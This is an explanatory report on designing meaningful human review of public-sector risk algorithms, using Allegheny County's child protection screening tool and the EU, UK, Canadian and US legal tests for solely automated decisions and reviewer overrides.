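# Designing meaningful human oversight of high-stakes public algorithms

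## What human review of a public algorithm involves

Public bodies use algorithms to help make decisions about individuals, such as whether a child protection office investigates a family, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, or whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Some are fixed rules or checklists, and others are statistical models built from years of administrative records. The agencies that use them usually promise human review, also called human oversight, in which an official makes the final decision or at least checks it. In practice, this can range from a careful second look by someone with the authority to decide otherwise to a click on a button.

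One of the most studied examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 for calls to its child protection hotline. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described it in the present tense in October 2026.

### One report, from the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline because a nine-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and unwashed. In its summary of research on such models, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the county's procedure for these calls. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations regardless of what any algorithm shows. A report like the teacher's falls into a less serious category, and the county can either screen it in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen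 it out, which means closing it without one.

A call screener takes down the allegation, checks the details with the teacher and against official records, and adds the other members of the household. The screener then clicks once to get a risk score, a number that an algorithm gives a case to show how likely some outcome is. In Allegheny, the score runs from 1 to 20 and shows how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The county's web page describes it more loosely as the likelihood of harm. The difference matters to anyone reading the score because courts order removal in response to suspected harm, and a child can be harmed without any court acting.

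Two county policies attach a recommended action to certain scores. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the home is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the default decision to screen in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out. All other scored reports show a number and no recommendation.

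The reviewer is the official or professional who sees the recommendation and makes or confirms the decision. Accounts of who that is in Allegheny differ. According to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), only the call-screening supervisors decide, after weighing the call, the score and the screener's advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of the tool's early period, says the screener decides and needs a supervisor's approval only to screen out calls with the highest scores. Anyone examining such a review should find out who actually makes the decision. In Allegheny, the score can directly affect only the screening decision, because the county hides the score from the investigators who take over afterwards.

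Suppose the teacher's report is labeled high-risk, but the supervisor closes it after learning that a caseworker already visits the family every week. Her decision is an override, which is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. It is a downward override because it is milder than the recommendation. If the label had been low-risk and she had ordered an investigation because the teacher mentioned a fresh bruise, the override would have been upward. Neither override breaks a rule, because the flag marks a default action that nobody is required to take, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

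The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations reviewed. It is hard to interpret without knowing which reports the agency counted. A report with a score of 15 comes with no recommendation, so a supervisor who closes it has not overridden anything. An agency that includes such reports in the total will make its staff appear to follow recommendations more often than they do.

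### Deciding a case, hearing a complaint, supervising the system

"Human oversight" refers to several kinds of work that different people do at different times. The supervisor reading the teacher's report decides an individual case. An appeals officer reconsiders a case after the person affected complains, often when the decision has taken effect. Managers, auditors and outside experts supervise the system as a whole. They consider whether to use the tool at all, what it should predict and whether it still works. Allegheny's child welfare leaders, for instance, read monthly quality reports on the tool.

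Opinions differ on which part of oversight to emphasize. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide from two American advocacy groups, argue that definitions of oversight limited to individual decisions are too narrow for public benefits. They want people who receive benefits to have a say from the planning stage onwards, including on whether the agency adopts an algorithm at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), concentrates on oversight during live operation, because a person can still intervene then before the output takes effect. This section also focuses on the individual decision, for the same reason, but a reviewer works much better when the other kinds of oversight are in place.

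For a time after the Allegheny tool launched, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that screeners still departed from many of the wrong scores. But a screener with one family's file can at most notice that a score looks odd. To locate the fault, someone has to compare thousands of live scores with recalculated ones, and repairing the queries then helps every later family.

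Complaints add facts that neither the database nor the reviewer had, and a series of successful complaints points to a kind of error that reviewers keep missing. However, complaints are more likely to reveal unnecessary investigations than reports the county closed too soon, because parents can object but small children will not.

### How reviewers misuse a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that result: omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a mistaken flag. A supervisor who lets a low-risk label stand although the caller described an injury commits an omission error. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an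 AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell markedly, and experienced radiologists were also affected.

People can also trust an algorithm too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than in a human who makes the same one. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to stake their reward on its forecasts, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster. At a hotline, a supervisor who remembers one absurd score of 20 might dismiss every later score of 20.

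Selective adherence is harder to spot because the reviewer follows recommendations that fit her stereotypes or prior views and rejects those that do not. In one of the experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. Advice from a human expert had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern again when they tested civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Selective adherence is therefore a risk to check for, but it is not inevitable.

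Reviewers can favor scores that match their own views even when no ethnic stereotype is involved. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment soon after the county introduced a tool similar to Allegheny's. When the score matched the team's view, someone remarked that it made sense and the team moved on, but when it did not, they looked for flaws in the tool. No one in the transcripts questioned a score that they agreed with.

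Not all of this is necessarily bias. The record of a decision doesn't show whether a caseworker rejected a score because she had a relevant fact or out of pique, or whether she agreed with it after careful thought or without looking. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that following a score is different from trusting it in child protection, where the predicted risk is only one of the considerations that bear on an investigation. They also suggest that the kind of task affects which error to expect. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in cockpits, where a person could in principle check the truth on the spot. Aversion appears more in forecasts of human behaviour, where every forecaster, human or machine, is sometimes wrong. Child protection, bail and parole largely involve this kind of forecasting.

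### Why keep a person, and what it costs

Agencies have a practical reason to keep a person in the process, because the data leave out relevant information. None of the Douglas County tool's 460 variables came from the report that the team was discussing. Caseworkers knew from the reports that a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother, or that a recent divorce seemed to have set off a parent's drinking. In four cases they closed the report because social workers or a counsellor were already dealing with the family. Only half of the Allegheny screeners surveyed for the department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), an evaluation of the tool's introduction, expressed confidence in its accuracy. The doubters pointed to circumstances they thought it missed, such as services that were already improving a family's situation.

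Staff can be wrong about what the data leave out, however. The Douglas County teams expected high scores for parents with a criminal record, although the model used no criminal records of parents. Few of them had learned how the scores came about. An official who corrects for an imagined flaw adds an error of her own. (Douglas County has since updated the tool, and its teams may read it differently now.)

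Officials also have a duty to consider the individual case, and the next section covers its legal form. A risk score describes a group. About 35 percent of children in Douglas County with the top score of 20 could expect to be living away from home within two years, but most would not. No calculation can determine which outcome applies to the child in the report under review. A legislature that gives officials discretion presumably wants someone to consider that question.

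The remaining reason is that someone should answer for the decision. A parent can demand reasons from a supervisor, and a court or a manager can hold her to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their choices showed less automation bias, so answerability may also improve the review itself. However, the EDPS warns against adding a person merely to deflect accountability for what the system does, and an agency could use a supervisor who signs whatever appears on the screen for that purpose.

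The argument against discretion is that two families in the same situation should get the same treatment, whoever answers the phone. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the Allegheny tool's developers, told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that she did not want an investigation to depend on the luck of which worker or supervisor received the call, but she also insisted that the algorithm should not replace workers' experience. The county's records from before 2016 give some support to her concern about luck. Staff then investigated 48 percent of the reports that the model would have placed in its lowest-risk group, and only one percent of those investigations led to a child's placement in care within two years. They closed about a quarter of the reports in the highest-risk group. Black children also faced investigation more often than white children, most clearly among the reports that the model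 would have scored as high-risk.

These figures measure the staff against the model's own ranking, so they cannot prove that each departure was a mistake. Showing staff a score also does not necessarily make their decisions more consistent. Evaluators from Stanford University studied the 11 Allegheny screeners who had handled many reports both before and after the launch and found no sign that they had become more consistent, though with so few screeners the study could have detected only a very large change. Consistency also has a drawback, because a faulty query affects every family whose score depends on it, rather than only those who call when an official is having a bad day.

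### What must be true for the reviewer to matter

Human review of an algorithm makes a difference only if it changes the outcome of some cases. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where officials accept outputs because a machine produced them, so the process works as an automated one would even though a human signs. The reverse happened in Douglas County, where people made the decisions and the score had almost no influence. Eiermann and colleagues found just two cases in which a high score changed the team's mind, and no significant association between scores and decisions.

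For a reviewer to correct anything, some recommendations must be wrong, and wrong in a way that shows in something she can see or find out before the decision takes effect. The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues from 2024, names four further conditions:

- The system gives her a means to intervene and to override its output.
- She has the information she needs to judge that output.
- She has agency, which includes being able to disagree without fearing for her position.
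- Her intentions fit the role, so that she is trying to protect the people affected.

Making staff responsible for review does not ensure that they examine each decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, raised debts against welfare recipients by matching income records. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many staff passed the notices on without examining them properly. An inspector who asked only whether a human had reviewed each notice could have concluded that the scheme met the requirement. For this or any other scheme, it is more useful to ask which of last month's decisions would have been different without human review.

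## The legal tests for meaningful review

Data protection law classifies a decision as "solely automated" if no person had a real part in making it. An agency has extra duties toward the person affected by such a decision and, in some countries, may not make the decision at all. The law needs a concept of meaningful human involvement so that an agency cannot avoid these rules by having someone click "approve". Meaningful involvement is review by a person who can and does influence the decision before it takes effect.

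Legal limits on automated decisions predate modern AI. In 1978, France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess someone's behaviour (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026).

### The European ban and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. In guidelines from 2017, the member states' data protection authorities interpreted the article as a prohibition, so an agency can violate it even if nobody objects.

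Rijo lists three exceptions. An organization may make a solely automated decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes the decision, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office rarely has a contract with a claimant, and a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Public bodies therefore mostly depend on an authorizing law, which must itself contain safeguards for the people affected. Without such a law, a public body may use an algorithm for significant decisions only if a person takes a meaningful part in them. (Police, prosecutors and prisons mostly fall under a separate EU directive, whose Article 11 contains a similar rule.)

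The agency must also tell people that it makes solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. An organization that regards these as a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. An agency avoids these disclosure duties if a person made the decision, so it has a motive to overstate what its reviewers do.

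Under the 2017 guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human check is only a token one. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automatically generated profile and have no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The standard for reviews after a complaint is much the same. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes the European requirement that the reviewer have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

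A recent case against Uber shows how a regulator applies this. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber was able to have people review these decisions, but the authority found that the review was ineffective and could not change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has ended the practices and appealed the fine, so a court may still disagree with the authority.

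### SCHUFA and scores that decide the outcome

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a bank refused a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. If SCHUFA was right, the applicant could not get the information the GDPR entitles people to from either company.

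The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organization receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, the Dutch government concluded that Article 22 can apply even if a person takes the final decision, as long as that decision depends mainly on an automatically generated probability.

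The guidelines focus on the reviewer's powers and conduct, while the judgment also considers how far the result depends on the score. A supervisor might read every file and still almost always decide as the score suggests. The Court did not specify how much reliance is too much. Its case involved two separate organizations and a private contract, so its reasoning extends most easily to a public body that buys scores from a company or receives them from another agency. If an agency scores cases for its own staff, it is clearly responsible for the decision, and the main question is again whether the staff's review is meaningful.

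In a 2025 paper that does not claim to interpret the law, the EDPS suggests caution when an agency's staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The agency should then presume that the system is making the decisions and organize human oversight accordingly.

### Dutch advice on choosing whom to check

Many public algorithms only select people for a closer look. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised on 10 October 2024 that agencies may use software in this way without a specific law if they meet certain conditions. They must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. A person must then judge the selected case, and the government's response to the Eerste Kamer said that any consequences may follow only after that meaningful human intervention. The government maintained that the advice applied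 SCHUFA to Dutch practice without weakening that ruling.

Whether that condition holds depends on how the selection affects the person. If a tax inspector rereads a return and finds nothing wrong, the taxpayer may never know. But if software selects a family for a child protection investigation, an investigator visits them, and most parents would call that a consequence. For such a tool, a person has to review the selection before the visit, as the supervisor at the Allegheny hotline does.

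In July 2025, after a public consultation, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens followed up with practical guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, the intervention should help staff decide thoughtfully and prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination. The guidance is a non-binding aid to designing a review, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has cited it in a letter asking the Dutch tax authority for a plan, so an agency that ignores it may have to explain why.

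### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version, in force since 5 February 2026, an organization may generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if it provides safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

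The rules are stricter for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A public body that uses such data in a solely automated decision needs either the person's explicit consent or, more realistically, both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorizes the decision. A council that calculates home care hours from medical records cannot rely on the four safeguards alone.

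A failed review can therefore make the decision itself unlawful in the EU. In the UK, the decision may still be lawful in principle, but an agency that believed its staff rather than the algorithm were deciding will probably not have given people the safeguards it owed them.

The new UK law also defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, which includes most risk scores. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of review count. The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) has the same definition for police and other law enforcement bodies, but covers only decisions with an adverse effect. These bodies may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting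 an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

The regulator's interpretation is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should meet at least these criteria:

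- She assesses the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement either. The review has to happen before the organization applies the decision, while someone can still change it, and the organization should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

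One of the ICO's examples shows why it matters to record how a reviewer reached a decision. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But the personnel file would look much the same if the manager issued a warning for every flag, without asking whether the terminal was broken or a late start had been agreed.

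Organizations often misjudge whether their decisions involve meaningful human review. The ICO examined automated recruitment tools with the voluntary help of more than 30 employers. Many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The problem may well extend to government. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, counts more than 100 systems on the UK government's public register of algorithmic tools in November 2025, including tools for scoring the risk of welfare claims and checking child maintenance.

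The UK regulator distinguishes human involvement from human intervention, which many other texts treat as the same. Involvement comes before the decision and determines whether it is solely automated. In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft, intervention is the review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. The reviewer needs powers and training similar to those required for involvement, and must also consider any new evidence from the person. The organization normally has one month to respond. Even a generous appeals process cannot make up for a first review that wasn't meaningful, because the decision was already solely automated when it took effect.

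The ICO does not seem to have published the final guidance by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO had planned to publish the final text in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The older guidance remains available, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the regulator will withdraw it only once the new text is final. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

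### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR and its UK version regulate decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. The Act's strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits and several uses in policing, border control and the courts. The high-risk list does not name child protection. The Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so it may not cover a simple points-based checklist, even though the same checklist can produce a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

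Article 14 applies to providers, the organizations that develop a system or have it developed under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
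- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A public body that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

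These articles go further than the GDPR in one respect, because they also apply to recommendations on which a careful person makes the final decision. But they generally do not require anyone to look at each case. Remote biometric identification is an exception, since two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An office could satisfy Article 14 by giving staff an override button and the training and authority to use it, even if they rarely open a file. The same office could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, so complying with the AI Act does not prove that a review is meaningful.

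The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies to these tools.

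### Federal rules in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, applies to federal departments and covers even systems that only assist an official. A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. Departments must also train staff to review, explain and oversee the system.

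The Canadian rule is easy to apply because it ties the need for a human decision to the stakes. It is less specific about the quality of that decision, so an official who confirmed every output could still count as the final decision-maker. The Treasury Board has revised the directive several times since 2019, so departments should check the current text before relying on these details.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Like the Court's phrase in SCHUFA, this definition depends on how much the output influences the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, arrange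 suitable human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. The memorandum replaced one that was a year old, so agencies should check whether a newer one has replaced it.

Neither the Canadian directive nor the American memorandum covers local government, so none of the rules described so far applies to the Allegheny hotline. Any legal duty to review its scores has to come from elsewhere, such as state law or the county's own policy.

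### One table of tests

The sources in the table differ in authority. SCHUFA binds courts in the EU, while the 2017 guidelines are the regulators' reading of the law. The ICO's criteria are still a draft, and the EDPS offers advice on good practice. No source contains every test, but together they give designers and inspectors a workable list.

| Test | What should be true | Sources that support it |
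|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the result herself. | EU guidelines; ICO draft; AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Competence | She understands what the system predicts and where it fails. | EU guidelines; ICO draft; AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; Canadian directive; US memorandum |
| Information | She sees the data behind the output and the other relevant facts of the case. | EU guidelines; ICO draft; EDPS; in part AI Act, Article 14 |
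| Time | She has long enough to examine the case. | EDPS; elsewhere only by implication |
| Timing before effect | She finishes before the decision affects the person. | ICO draft; Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens; Canadian directive at levels III and IV |
| Real influence | The result depends on her judgment as well as on the output. | EU guidelines; SCHUFA; ICO draft |

Of the tests for meaningful review, sufficient time has the weakest legal support. None of the legal texts sets a minimum, so an inspector has to infer one from the duty to consider the relevant data. The EDPS calls for sufficient time and notes that the amount depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

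The table has no row for sanctions, meaning any penalty for disagreeing, from dismissal or a poor appraisal to extra work or blame. Article 22, the 2017 guidelines and SCHUFA do not mention them. Neither do the UK legislation, the ICO's 2026 draft, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, the Canadian directive or the US memorandum. An agency could satisfy the wording of all of these and still give a poor appraisal to every official who overrides a score.

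In a 2019 post, the ICO said it wanted reviewers to have the authority to override a system and to be confident that they would not be penalized for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). As noted earlier, the EDPS asks for the same. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which a later section covers, gives binding protection, but only to reviewers at companies such as Uber. For other reviewers, one can argue that a reviewer's authority is not real if she loses her job for using it. That is a reasonable reading of "authority", but it does not appear in the texts.

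### Three reviewers who might fail

Suppose an official in a European benefits office spends about six seconds confirming each recommendation to stop someone's payments. She has the authority to refuse, and she acts before the payments stop. But she cannot read the income records in six seconds, so the review fails the tests of information and time, and it is hard to see how she could have influenced the result.

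Speed alone does not show whether her review was meaningful. She may have studied the file the day before, or the recommendation may depend on a single fact that she can see at a glance, such as a date of death. An inspector should therefore check which documents she opened and when. If she opened none, the office is making solely automated decisions. In an EU country, it needs a law that authorizes them. In the UK, it must give every claimant the four safeguards, and a claimant whose payments stopped because of health data may have a stronger complaint.

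Another official reads each case carefully but cannot change the recommendation. If she disagrees, she can only send the case to a senior colleague. She may pass the tests of competence, information and time, but she fails the test of authority, because both the European guidelines and the ICO's draft expect the reviewer to be able to change the decision. Australia's aged care assessment tool, which a later section covers, raises a similar problem.

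The colleague's review can be meaningful for the cases that reach him, provided that he has the power to decide otherwise and the decision waits until he has finished. The cases that the first official does not escalate are harder to classify. If she can stop any decision by escalating it, she influences the outcome, and an agency could argue that the two officials together form one meaningful review. That argument is plausible if escalation is easy and often successful, but it fails if the payment stops while the case is in the queue or if the colleague sends nearly everything back unchanged. Giving the first official the power to decide is much simpler for the agency.

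An official may have the authority to override a system, along with training, the full file and enough time, yet never do so. The European guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a profile without actually influencing the result. According to Data Protection Report, a 2019 ICO post similarly warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Under SCHUFA, a perfect match between scores and results also suggests that the decisions draw strongly on the scores.

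A record of zero overrides is more suspicious when the reviewer has handled more cases and when the system errs more often. Suppose 2 percent of the system's recommendations are wrong, and a competent reviewer notices half of those and never overturns a correct one. She would then override one recommendation in 100 on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that she overrides nothing is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of cases, which is about 37 percent after 100 cases and less than 1 percent after 500. A new reviewer with no overrides may not have met an error she could detect, but this becomes very unlikely after a year of full-time work.

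Even then, the agency cannot infer the cause from the lack of overrides alone. The system may be more accurate than expected, the reviewer may trust it too much, or she may have learned that her manager dislikes overrides. The agency can check whether her notes show that she weighed facts the system lacked. It can also place a few cases with deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones and see whether she corrects them. If she has no such notes and lets the wrong recommendations through, the agency should treat its decisions as solely automated, even if her job description gives her the power to override the system.

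## How often welfare and child protection staff override scores

Staff in American child protection offices depart from algorithms quite often. Supervisors in Allegheny County closed between a fifth and a third of the reports their tool had flagged for investigation. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, saw a similar score and almost always kept the decision they had already made. The figures are hard to compare because some tools recommend an action while others only show a score, and because researchers studying the same tool have counted different things.

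### The mandatory flag in Allegheny

Most research on overrides in Allegheny covers the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county used from August 2016 to November 2018. It differed from the version described at the start. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that it combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the report. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Each model scored every child in the report from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest of these scores.

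If the foster care model gave any child a score of 18 or more, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in". A report could show a 19 without the label if the 19 came from the model for repeat reports. Despite the word "mandatory", a supervisor could still close a labeled report if she documented her reasons. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the label applied to 29.3 percent of the children in reports where staff had a choice. With that many children flagged, it would be surprising if supervisors had agreed every time.

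Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors overrode the flag and closed the report for 21.0 percent of the flagged children. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied much of the same period and found that staff overrode the score and did not investigate in 34 percent of the cases shown as mandatory.

The two teams used different data. Cheng and colleagues counted each child in each report up to May 2018 and used scores that the county had recalculated afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues stopped at December 2017 and used the label that staff saw, which was sometimes wrong. Among cases that deserved the label according to the recalculated scores, they found that staff closed 29 percent. That is closer to 21 percent but still well above it, probably because the teams excluded different cases. An override rate for Allegheny is therefore best given as a range, with a note on what it counts.

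### What staff did when the score was wrong

The faulty database queries in the tool's early months produced some wrong scores, which allowed a test that researchers could not ethically have staged. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score shown for each report with the score the model should have produced. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the launch. They left out reports without a score, reports that the county was legally required to investigate, and reports on families already under investigation. Most of the errors were small, but some wrongly gave a family the mandatory label or wrongly removed it.

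Staff investigated 57 percent of the cases flagged by mistake and closed the other 43 percent. That 43 percent is the hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. Staff closed correctly flagged cases less often, at a rate below the overall 34 percent, so they could tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whether or not it appeared, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. Staff showed no such pattern when scores were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They were good at noticing danger that the tool had missed, but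 weaker at dismissing false alarms. This may be the safer tendency for a hotline, but the burden fell on families whom the county investigated because of a software fault.

"Wrong" in this study means that the computer miscalculated the score, not that an investigation would have been a mistake, since even a correctly calculated score can be misleading. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after investigators, who never see the score, had visited the family. In investigations where the displayed score was 11 to 15, they opened a case more than half the time if the score was an underestimate, compared with 15 percent of the time otherwise. This is good evidence that the staff had reacted to something real.

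The tool did influence decisions. The overall share of reports that the county investigated stayed at around 45 percent, presumably because staffing limits how many it can investigate. But among cases that met the criterion for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent afterwards. If the label caused that rise, families who lost it through the fault should have been investigated less often, but they were not. Staff may have learned from the scores what a high-risk history looks like and then recognized it without help, though there is not enough data to tell.

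De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff caught so many errors. Staff could still open the administrative records, which showed the correct history even while the tool was reading zeros, and they had time to do so. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a raw file. Screeners who joined later may never have acquired that habit, and nobody knows whether they would do as well. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the file.

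### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues applied a hypothetical rule to the reports in which staff had a choice: the county would investigate every report scoring 15 or more and close the others. Under this rule, the county would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff's actual decisions led to rates of 61.8 and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points.

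The staff narrowed the gap by disagreeing in both directions:

| Share of all children in each group | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would investigate, staff closed | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| The rule would close, staff investigated | 13.1% | about 19.5% |

The paper gives 29.5 percent for the last figure, but its totals add up only with 19.5 percent. Altogether, staff departed from the imagined rule for roughly 36 percent of the children, but this is not an override rate because the county never had such a rule.

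The comparison with an automatic rule also makes the staff look a little better than it should. The gap was 11.3 points between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool arrived, so staff with the tool did only about two points better than staff without it. The cut-off of 15 matters too, because it gives the second-largest gap of any cut-off between 10 and 20. However, the staff's decisions were less unequal than the rule's at every one of these cut-offs.

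A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. If children in one group were in more danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that the algorithm predicted its target outcomes better than the staff did. But those outcomes are a poor measure of need. Children whom the county investigates are more likely to enter foster care, partly because they were investigated, and children whose reports it closes are more likely to be reported again. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision. The staff were also trying to judge whether a child was in danger now, which is a different task from predicting those outcomes.

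To find out how staff decided, the researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. One screener had a report with a score of 20 about a family whose child was already in custody. She wanted to close it because an investigation would achieve nothing. Another screener had a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended closing it, but he planned to override the recommendation because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar one before. Both screeners relied on facts in the report that staff felt the tool did not properly take into account.

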